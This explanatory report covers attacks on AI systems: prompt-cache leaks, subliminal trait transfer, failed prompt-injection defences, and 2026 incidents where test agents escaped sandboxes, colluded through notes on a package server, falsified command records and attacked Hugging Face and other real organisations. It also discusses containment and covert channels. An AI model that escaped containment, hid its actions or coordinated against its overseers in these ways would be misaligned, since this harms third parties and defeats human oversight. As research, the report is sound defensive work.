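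In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. The average precision for recognising a cached prompt was mostly around 0.8, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. One test cost less than nine dollars. But the test can miss caches. It found no difference in DeepSeek's timing, although DeepSeek stated openly that it cached prompts and its responses confirmed this.

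The attacker has to correctly guess a long stretch of the victim's prompt, starting from its beginning. Detection accuracy fell towards chance as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown prompt one token at a time by testing every possible next token, because they could not reliably detect one extra cached token. If a test gives a false hit once in 1,000 tries, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces about 100 false hits at every step. Repeating the measurement does not help much, because the attacker's first attempt caches the guess, and that alone may make later attempts fast.

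The realistic danger is therefore that an attacker who knows a company's standard form could test likely entries for the one blank that contains private information, which is a narrower threat than reading other people's prompts. Gu and colleagues also inferred from the timing that an OpenAI model with an unpublished design processes text strictly from left to right, because only such models can reuse the start of a prompt when the end differs.

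Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers and keeps most of the speed gained from caching, since different customers seldom send long prompts with the same beginning. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them. Some providers, including OpenAI, allow cache sharing within a customer organisation, reasonably assuming that the organisation controls who belongs to it.

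In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found a case where this assumption fails. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes users' requests to many model providers, normally with its own credentials, so a provider sees all these users as one organisation. In late 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. When customers connected directly, all three kept them apart. Through the gateway, one user got cached results from another user's prompt at all three, although at OpenAI this happened in only 4.8 percent of attempts. When users supplied their own credentials to the gateway, the sharing stopped.

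At Groq, the evidence came from a response field that gives the number of tokens read from the cache, because the timing differences were too small to pass Fahey's test. A defender who made every response take the same time would still have leaked this information in plain text. Gu and colleagues reported that token-by-token extraction was not feasible, although Fahey writes that they had shown it was.

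The providers and the gateway each worked as designed, and the leak appeared only when they were combined. An analyst at either company could have diagrammed that company's entire system without finding it.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. They can filter out unsuitable text first, assuming that a trait can pass to the new model only through text that expresses it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that contradicts this assumption.

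Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a second model, the student, which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often answered cats, although nothing in its training data mentioned them.

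Other researchers have traced the effect to the numbers on which teacher and student would have disagreed. When they excluded those numbers from the training, the effect disappeared. The teacher's instruction slightly changes which digits it prefers. The student has to adjust its weights to imitate those digits, and some adjustments that produce the right digits also make it more likely to say "cat".

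Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can have. Students picked up the preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles most strongly at rank 64. The effect was weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when all of the weights were trained.

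The effect also depended on the surrounding text. Student models were trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. They named wolves in up to 50 percent of answers when the same instruction was present again. Without any opening instruction, the figure was about 13 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model.

These experiments used small models with public weights, and Nief and colleagues found no effect in one model, Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in larger OpenAI models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so the evidence does not establish that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had.

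Because the channel is fragile, it is harder to use on purpose, but a transferred trait can also be harder to notice. The student named wolves half the time when the opening instruction was present, but a tester who left the instruction out would have seen only a slight preference for them. A filter applied to the training data would have detected only numbers.

### Testing against attacks that the defence has not seen

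Defenders can get some idea of how well a defence handles unforeseen attacks by leaving some attacks out of its development and testing it against them later. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) did this for image classifiers. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify the altered images correctly. Most researchers then tested the model against the same kind of attack it had trained on.

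Kang and colleagues tested it against others, using a score that allows for some attacks being stronger than others. They run an attack at six strengths and add up the model's six accuracies, *a*₁ to *a*₆. They then add up *b*₁ to *b*₆, the best accuracies that models trained against that very attack reach at the same strengths. The score, called unforeseen adversarial robustness, is

UAR = 100 × (*a*₁ + … + *a*₆) / (*b*₁ + … + *b*₆).

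The table shows models trained against the most common attack, which changes every pixel by up to a fixed amount. A score of 50 against an attack means that the model does half as well as a defence built for that attack. The overall score is the average across six attacks, including artificial fog, artificial snow and a distortion that bends the image.

| Largest change per pixel in training | Accuracy on normal images | Score on the trained attack | Average score on six other attacks |
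|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training against one attack helped against the others. But going from 4 to 16 made the model better against the attack used in training and worse against the others, so a developer who tested only against the training attack would have thought the defence was still improving. Training against a different pixel attack worked better, though the average score on the six other attacks never rose above about 51.

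These models are old, but the difficulty remains. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that researchers later assembled 18 more attacks for such tests. It adds that when a defence works against one attack, little is known about which others it will stop. The six attacks in the score were also unforeseen only in the sense that the model's training did not account for them, since Kang and colleagues had to think of them first. A high score is evidence of robustness to attacks that resemble the six, but almost no evidence of robustness to prompt injection.

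### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Language-model defences have done worse when the attacker could study them. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its developer's rules). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

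The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or automatic searches that nobody had adapted to the defence. A defence can block every attack on a fixed list without making the model much safer. Two defences that let through as few as 1 percent of the attacks on one such list let through more than 95 percent of attacks adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario they tried.

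They needed no new class of attack, and they write that carefully applying existing ideas was enough. The defences therefore failed against new instances of known classes. Nobody yet has a defence that covers a whole class of text attacks on language models.

The study is a limited guide to practice. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a real service can combine several, suspend accounts that make many failed attempts, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

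### New classes or finer divisions

Organisations that catalogue attacks on AI have had to revise their lists several times. The best-known list, from the software security foundation OWASP, covers ten risks for applications that use language models. Its 2023 and 2025 editions both begin with prompt injection. The later edition adds "system prompt leakage" (the exposure of a developer's hidden instructions) and "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern the databases that many applications search for relevant text. It also widens "model denial of service" into "unbounded consumption" and removes the separate entries for "insecure plugin design" and "model theft".

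Most of these changes split or regroup existing categories. Leaking a developer's instructions is a case of "sensitive information disclosure", which was already on the 2023 list. The entry on databases names a component that the earlier list did not single out, but attackers mostly use it to insert false data or read private data, both familiar aims. Since the list always has ten entries, its length can't show how many classes exist.

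MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains a larger catalogue called ATLAS. It began in 2020 as a table of attacks on machine learning, before anyone had described prompt injection. Later versions added prompt injection, divided it into direct and indirect forms, and included techniques aimed at AI agents. Prompt injection was a new kind of attack, because nothing in the original table would have led a defender to separate instructions from data. The division into two forms came from noticing another route for the same attack.

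Chhabra and colleagues further divide prompt injection by whether anyone intended it and whether it arrives as text, image, video or sound. They say that their categories can overlap. A malicious instruction hidden in a picture on a web page is indirect, intentional and visual, so adding up the attacks in each category would count it three times. The divisions still help defenders, because a filter that checks only text will miss an instruction in a sound recording.

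Whether an attack counts as new depends partly on how abstractly one describes it. Pirch and colleagues explain many weaknesses of AI agents with decades-old principles from operating systems. Prompt injection is an old problem at that level of description, since they treat mixing trusted and untrusted text in one context as a violation of process isolation, the rule that keeps one program out of another's memory.

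A more practical test is whether the old remedy still works. Separate prompt caches stop the leak between customers that shared caches allow, and padding and steady transmission work against traffic analysis if the provider will pay for them. By this test, both leaks belong to old classes that designers failed to look for in a new product. Pirch and colleagues also find that established techniques would fix many of the weaknesses in agents. But older remedies do not carry over well to prompt injection, adversarial examples and subliminal learning, which all exploit how a network learns or interprets its input. For example, an operating system can put two programs in separate areas of memory, but a model has to read an email and the user's request together to answer a question about the email.

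### Why nobody can list the inputs

A defender cannot avoid the question of classes by checking every input, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, about the length of a short sentence. A computer that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶ by now.

A system can have too many possible inputs to test one by one and still be proven correct. Engineers can prove that a circuit for multiplying two 64-bit numbers handles all of its roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs correctly, because multiplication has an exact definition and the circuit's regular structure lets one argument cover a vast number of cases. In a language model, however, small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable changes in behavior, as Nasr and colleagues point out. A safe response to one phrasing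 of a request therefore does not prove that the model will respond safely to another.

Attacks on image classifiers are slightly easier to define than attacks on language models. A researcher can define an attack as any change of up to a certain size to a given picture, and then try to prove that no such change alters the label. Someone attacking a language model does not have to stay close to any original text, and can send a story, a table, a computer program or a message in a language that the testers do not speak.

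Even with a complete list of texts, a defender could not mark each one as safe or dangerous. "Send the invoice to Fred" is an ordinary instruction if the user wrote it and an attack if it came from a stranger's email, so a filter needs information about the source of the text. The agent's software usually has that information when the email arrives, but the model then receives the email and the user's request as one text. Whatever that text contains, the software can still block anything from being sent to an address that the user has not approved.

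## AI agents that left their test environments

Several times in 2026, AI agents reached computers that their operators had meant to keep off limits. Most of these agents were being tested on how well they could break into systems. These tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag, from a protected machine. In a few tests the protected machine was the agent's own host, so the task was to escape from the sandbox.

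### A virtual machine on one researcher's computer

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2026, describes a test of this kind. A researcher set up a virtual machine on an ordinary Linux computer and asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of it and read a flag on the host. The virtual machine relied on QEMU, the host program that VMScape also attacked, and on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. The model escaped three times by the post's count, although the first attempt only crashed the host.

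In that first attempt, the agent found that the host's kernel had a flaw made public a few weeks earlier. Nobody had published code to exploit it, so the agent wrote its own, and the computer froze. The assumption that the host was up to date was wrong.

The researcher then installed the newest kernel available for Debian 12, an older version of Linux that people choose for its stability. This time the agent got out by combining two flaws in libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to the network. One flaw was publicly known, but Debian 12 still shipped a vulnerable version. The library's developers had fixed the other without labelling it a security problem. The researcher had never heard of libslirp and had assumed that Debian's updates included every important fix.

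For the third attempt, the researcher built QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code and left out features the test did not need. The agent worked for about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches. It escaped by combining three previously unknown flaws with a fourth that Linux developers had fixed, though the fix had not reached Debian. This disproved the assumption that an agent could not find and combine new flaws in current software within a day.

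The agent also found four flaws that it did not use. One needed a display, which the researcher had switched off. Another gave it some control over the host's files, but a Linux feature called AppArmor blocked access to the ones it needed. Removing features might have stopped the successful attack too. A reader's comment on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini as writing that one of the flaws was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and 2003.

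During the third attempt, the agent noticed that the researcher had switched off the kernel's defences against hardware flaws. It tried to use such flaws to read the host's memory, but the results were too unreliable. The processor was an AMD Zen 3, a type that VMScape affects, so a usable leak probably existed. The failure suggests that such leaks are still hard for an agent to exploit, though this was only one attempt.

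The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines and that its designers kept small for security. The agent did crash the computer through kernel flaws that already had fixes, and the researcher thinks it might have escaped with more time.

One researcher ran this test, without repeated trials. The agent started outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, because failed attempts were likely to crash the machine. An agent on the host can look up which kernel and libraries to attack, but one confined to the virtual machine would have to work this out. The test is good evidence that an agent can find and combine such flaws, but weaker evidence of how quickly one that started inside would escape. An operator might also notice the crashes, since the researcher had to restart the computer by hand.

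Fixes are slow to reach users of other software besides Debian. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running code written by AI. When developers coordinated the disclosure of a flaw, the underlying isolation software typically had a fix the same day. The products built on that software took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt new versions. One of them uses Firecracker, which can make only 55 kinds of request to the host's kernel, the fewest the paper measured. But by default, operators who ran this product on their own servers got a version of Firecracker that had not changed for 399 days.

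### Tests built from known flaws

A container is a sandbox that restricts what a program can see and do but, unlike a virtual machine, shares the host's kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) presented SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent tries to get out of a container. Each task includes a deliberate weakness of a documented kind. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the container software or its settings, and six are in the kernel. The agent is told to escape but not which weakness to look for. The container runs inside a virtual machine that serves as the host, so an agent that escapes the container is still isolated.

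The first models tested had five attempts at each task. The larger ones usually solved the tasks that would take a professional less than half an hour, most of which involved careless configuration. At level three of five in difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, and no model solved any task at the top two levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a large number of them.

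Soon after publication, Marchand and colleagues found that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so well that the public tasks could no longer measure its limits. But the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the earlier ones. Success rose steadily with the number of tokens, so part of the improvement probably came from the higher limit.

These scores don't measure unforeseen attacks, because every task has a known solution. Marchand and colleagues left out zero-days, escapes from virtual machines, hardware side channels and attempts to persuade the operators. During the benchmark's development, however, models found four ways to reach the flag that the designers had not intended. Two used default login details in the surrounding virtual machine, and another used a flaw in a kernel that the designers had chosen for a different weakness. The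 designers had assumed that the weakness they planted was the only one. They discovered the unintended routes by reading transcripts of successful runs.

The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) discusses two related tests. RedCode measures whether agents will run or write code known to be risky. Agents refused dangerous operating-system commands more readily than code with subtle bugs. SandboxEval tests the environment by checking whether a model's code can leak data, change files without permission or reach the network, so it can reveal a badly configured sandbox before an agent does.

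### Internet access that the testers allowed

In July 2026, a test went wrong at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where most of Marchand's co-authors work. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve exercises on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of that model's 43 runs. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

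In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts.

No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and AISI says that this was not an escape. AISI had wrongly assumed that agents would use the internet only to fetch tools. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without this fault.

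AISI's monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

### One permitted path

The largest incident of the year also began with a test, in which OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published by OpenAI in August 2026, describes what happened.

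Each agent worked in its own container and could not connect to the internet directly. To get software packages, it used an internal server running Artifactory, which fetched them from the internet and kept copies. The designers assumed that agents could use this single permitted path only to get packages. But because the server opened internet connections in response to agents' requests, an agent that could make it fetch something else would have a way out.

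The design also assumed that agents in different containers could not communicate, but they all used the same login for the package server, Artifactory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activity separate. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research.

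On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have it and left a note on the package server asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. Their shared login allowed them to write files, so they did not have to exploit a flaw. Lampson would have called this a storage channel, since one program could write what another could read. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly with information from these notes.

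### Four alarms

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem before it reached anyone else:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the notes, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server for messages and as a route to other machines | The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
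| 5 July | The package server had failed under the agents' activity, and an intruder had taken administrator rights | They took the server offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by the package server's internal accounts | They stopped the tests, and on 20 July they linked the activity to an attack on another company |

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, within a day of the restart, an agent reached a public web page through the rebuilt server. The rebuild had erased the old notes and removed the shared login from new runs. But the minimal rights agents needed to install packages still allowed them to create folders on the server, so they put their messages in the folder names.

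According to METR, the main message board began when one agent decided that its task was impossible and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few were GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July, an agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets to obtain more credentials and run their own code. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped running for reasons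 METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The company announced the attack three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the discovery.

An analyst would have struggled to predict why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability, though OpenAI had no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR's explanation seems better supported, since it is based on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents already had the flags.

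According to both accounts, impossible tasks played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent that cannot solve its task as intended can only try approaches that its operators did not intend.

### An open path at Anthropic's partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. All six took place in or through an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed, although the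 earliest case dated from April.

In four runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. When the model could not reach the simulated target, it attacked the real company and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In a fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to continue its attack. In a sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

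The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but continued in all four runs. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, but six runs of three models on different tasks cannot show this.

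In Fortune, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had said its models "broke out" of their environment. Anthropic's own account is that the models used an open path and did not deliberately try to escape. The difference matters because defenders could have prevented these incidents without foreseeing a new attack, by checking from inside the environment whether the internet was reachable.

### Sorting the causes

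The table gives the assumption that failed in each case and the main cause:

| Case | Assumption that failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, first attempt (crash only) | The host's kernel is up to date | Known flaw left unpatched |
| Trail of Bits, second attempt | The distribution passes on every important fix | Known flaws left unpatched, in an unlisted combination |
| Trail of Bits, third attempt | An agent cannot find and combine new flaws in a day | Mostly new instances of known classes, in an unlisted combination |
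| SandboxEscapeBench, unintended routes | The planted weakness is the only one | Misconfiguration; known flaw left unpatched |
| AISI's 122 runs | Agents use the internet only to fetch tools | None of these, since AISI allowed the access |
| OpenAI, messages between agents | Agents in separate containers cannot communicate | New instance of a known class |
| OpenAI, route to the internet | Agents can use the package server only for packages | New instances of a known class |
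| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | The tests cannot affect other companies | Unlisted combination of leaked credentials and new instances |
| OpenAI, takeover of an internal machine on 19 July | The machine's kernel is up to date | Known flaw left unpatched |
| Anthropic's three incidents | The environment has no internet access | Misconfiguration |

Misconfigurations of this kind had occurred before 2026. Marchand and colleagues recall that in 2024, during another capture-the-flag test, OpenAI's o1 model found an exposed control interface for the container software and used it to read protected files. Designers of later tests could have included exposed services in their lists of threats.

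### Missed ideas and missed alarms

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen that agents would turn a package server into a message board, as they did in May. Even afterwards, one of METR's investigators wrote a personal post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had identified both the message board and the use of the server to reach other machines, so a more complete list of attacks would not have helped them much. They needed a reason to treat what they saw as an emergency. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test is doing roughly what its operators asked, which probably made the alarm easy to dismiss. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

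On 5 July the staff acted mostly against the particular flaws they had found. The package server could still fetch material from outside, and agents could still leave text on it for others to read. Agents therefore needed only one more flaw of each known kind, and they found both within about a day of the restart. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed the server from this environment.

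Anthropic received no alarm. It assumed that there was no internet access and told the model so in the prompt, but nobody had tested whether this was true. AISI knew exactly what access it had given, but was slow to ask whether newer models had made that access dangerous.

### Whether any attack was of a new kind

None of the cases clearly needed an unknown class of attack. The closest to one is the cooperation between hundreds of agents, which OpenAI calls the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. METR found that the group did things no agent could have done alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks. A threat model that described the attacker as one agent in one container would not have covered this cooperation.

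A threat list would have missed this attack because it described the attacker wrongly, even though the individual steps were familiar. The established remedy of preventing agents from leaving messages for one another also applies here, because without those messages they cannot organise an attack in this way.

Two gaps in the public record make the conclusion less certain. OpenAI's report says that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, but not how. Trail of Bits is withholding the details of one kernel flaw until the fixes have spread. Either the method or the flaw could turn out to be unusual, though both organisations describe the attacks in ordinary terms.

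The cases show that known classes of attack were enough in 2026. They provide little evidence about what agents could do if the familiar routes were closed, because an agent that can get in with a weak password has no reason to invent a new kind of attack. The one agent known to have tried hardware flaws failed, then found an easier way out.

### What a successful escape might leave behind

Each of these incidents became public because someone noticed it. AISI's monitoring picked up an unusual network, and the agents' messages helped bring down OpenAI's package server. Anthropic found its cases only when it went looking, up to three months late, and neither of the two victims it had managed to contact had detected anything. Its figure of six runs in 141,006 includes only the runs that reviewers recognised, so the true number could be higher.

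OpenAI's agents also tried to hide what they were doing. METR estimates that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contain falsified records of commands. All the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR acknowledges that a more ambitious and successful attempt might not be visible in a transcript at all, but argues that one would expect to find some intermediate attempts first. The lack of such attempts is reasonable evidence against large-scale concealment in this incident, but it would be weaker evidence about an agent that needed only one attempt.

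The investigation had other limits. Agents had administrator access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so METR cannot rule out that some messages had changed. There were also far too many transcripts for people to read, so METR gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR says it might not have noticed if the model had misled it. It has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

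Anthropic's reviewers looked for connections to the internet. A side channel between two programs on the same computer does not need an internet connection, so a review like theirs would not have found an escape through one. There is no evidence that any agent has escaped this way, and the failed hardware attempt suggests that it would be difficult.

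## Containing a capable AI without a complete list

An operator who cannot list every attack can still choose defences that do not depend on such a list. If no cable leaves the room, for example, she doesn't need to know what the program inside would have sent over one. Defences of this kind usually make the system slower or less useful, and each relies on an assumption that an attacker might find to be false.

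Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, described what a container for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks, would have to do. They wanted researchers to be able to test such a system without knowing how intelligent it was or what it was trying to achieve. They set six requirements:

- The container blocks every input and output that the developers did not intend, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk.
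- The AI cannot alter the logs and debugging information, or even know about them.
- Tripwires, which are automatic checks that stop a run if something looks wrong, work reliably, and the AI cannot remove them or inspect them closely.
- Running a test again with the same inputs gives the same result.
- Staff can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- Tests that run at the same time cannot pass information to each other.

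No software met all six requirements in 2016, though Babcock and colleagues thought someone could build software that did, mostly from existing parts. Ten years later, OpenAI's test environment failed the last requirement because its agents could leave notes for each other.

### Removing what the guest and host share

In the shared-folder example, the guest can learn about the host by timing the cache because both use the same one. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer with two sets of processor cores, one for the AI model and one for the hypervisor, the software that supervises the model. Each set has its own caches and main memory, and no wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. To use a disk or a network, the model writes a request in a small shared region and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request and operates the device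 itself. The hypervisor can also pause the model, read its memory and clear its caches and predictors.

This design blocks every attack that requires sharing a cache or a branch predictor with the hypervisor, including attacks that nobody has thought of. However, it requires designing and manufacturing new chips, and some of their capacity will go to waste. If the hypervisor is busy 5 percent of the time, its cores sit idle the rest of the time. Every request to a graphics processor also has to go through the hypervisor, which would probably slow the model down.

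The design still assumes that whatever the two sides share reveals little. The model's cores have their own timer, so the model could measure how long the hypervisor takes to answer a request. The two sets of cores may also share a power supply.

Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* describes this as a general choice between inefficiency and side channels whenever several users share a resource. For example, housemates who share a bathroom learn when the others shower, unless each has fixed hours. Redwood Research expects AI companies to feel pressure to share more. Human researchers accept some wasted computing power so that they can work in separate environments without disturbing each other. AI workers might instead share one server and coordinate by hand, which would be faster but would make it much harder to track what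 passes between them. But AI workers could also put up with detailed permission rules that people would find intolerable.

An operator gives up much less by removing features than by removing shared hardware. In the Trail of Bits test, for example, the operator would have lost nothing by leaving out a feature for very old versions of Windows. But this helps only with features that the work does not require.

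### Permitting only named actions

Even if defenders cannot list every attack, an operator can write a complete list of the actions an AI is permitted to take, because the operator decides what goes on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that it may be feasible to give AI coding agents read-only access to the internet, plus write access to a short list of sites. Human engineers could not work under these limits because their tasks are too varied, so an AI agent is easier to contain in this respect.

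Allowing only listed actions causes delays, because somebody has to approve anything else. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that people who spend much of their time approving actions they did not initiate will start to approve them without proper checks. They recommend giving each agent a temporary identity with only the permissions its current task needs. Three of them work for Irregular, the company that ran the test environment in Anthropic's incidents, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations.

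The operator also has to assume that a permitted action does only what its name suggests. OpenAI's package server, for example, was meant only for fetching. Even read-only access lets an agent send information. Suppose an agent may fetch any of 1,024 pages on a website, and an accomplice can see which pages it requests. Each choice of page conveys 10 bits, so 26 requests are enough to send a 256-bit key.

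Permissions cannot separate good and bad uses of the same action either. Many agents keep files between tasks, such as notes on what they have learned, and must be able to change them. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) examines cases where a malicious web page or message takes over such an agent. The harmful changes come from the same account as the legitimate ones and go to the same files, so a rule about who may write where cannot separate them.

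### Physical separation and slow leaks

An air gap blocks every attack that needs a network connection, but Babcock and colleagues point out that it does not protect the logs or the hardware inside. Developers may also create their own connections to get around technical problems. An air gap also makes the AI much less useful and its developers' work harder.

Mickens and colleagues would add equipment that can disconnect a running system's network and power cables, damage them so that someone has to replace them, or destroy the whole machine by fire or flooding. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. In other emergencies, a misbehaviour detector has to notice the problem first. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a trusted component and don't specify how it works.

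An isolated computer can still leak information through radio waves, heat or sound. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants to send. Suppose a leak carries one bit per second. A large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, might occupy a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so sending them would take about 250,000 years. A 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

If the operator replaces the key every two minutes, the leak reveals only about 120 bits of each one. The attacker would have to guess the other 136, which is not feasible with any known method.

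Gekker and colleagues propose networks with a mathematically proved limit on how much data a computer or an AI agent can send out. At a limit of about 25,000 bits per second, a terabyte would take ten years to send out, but about 500 words of text could still leave every second, enough to keep a hundred people reading at normal speed. A company with millions of users would need a much higher limit, so the idea better suits AI systems that work inside a company. The limit has to cover every route out, and it protects only large files.

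### Information that goes in

An outgoing channel lets someone outside learn about the computation, as when a guest sends a message by heating the processor. An incoming channel lets the program learn about its surroundings, as when a guest times its own memory reads to learn what the host is doing.

Outgoing channels are very hard to close completely because every computation uses power and gives off heat, which someone outside can measure with any instrument. An incoming channel works only if the outside world affects something in the program's computation, such as a clock reading, the order in which two threads finish, or an error in memory.

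Some people therefore propose closing incoming channels by making the computation deterministic, meaning that its stated inputs completely determine its result. A deterministic program gives the same result on every computer that runs it correctly, so the result cannot depend on the computer's location or surroundings. The operator would have to remove access to clocks and hardware random numbers, and stop threads from affecting one another in an unpredictable order. Blockchains already run programs this way because many computers have to agree on the result. Babcock and colleagues want AI containers to be deterministic too, with all randomness coming from a recorded starting number, mainly so that researchers can reproduce and study faults.

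One objection is that making the work always happen in the same order would slow down large AI models, which run on many processors at once, because some processors would have to wait for others. Supporters think the slowdown would be small, but others doubt that running large models without any unpredictable timing is practical.

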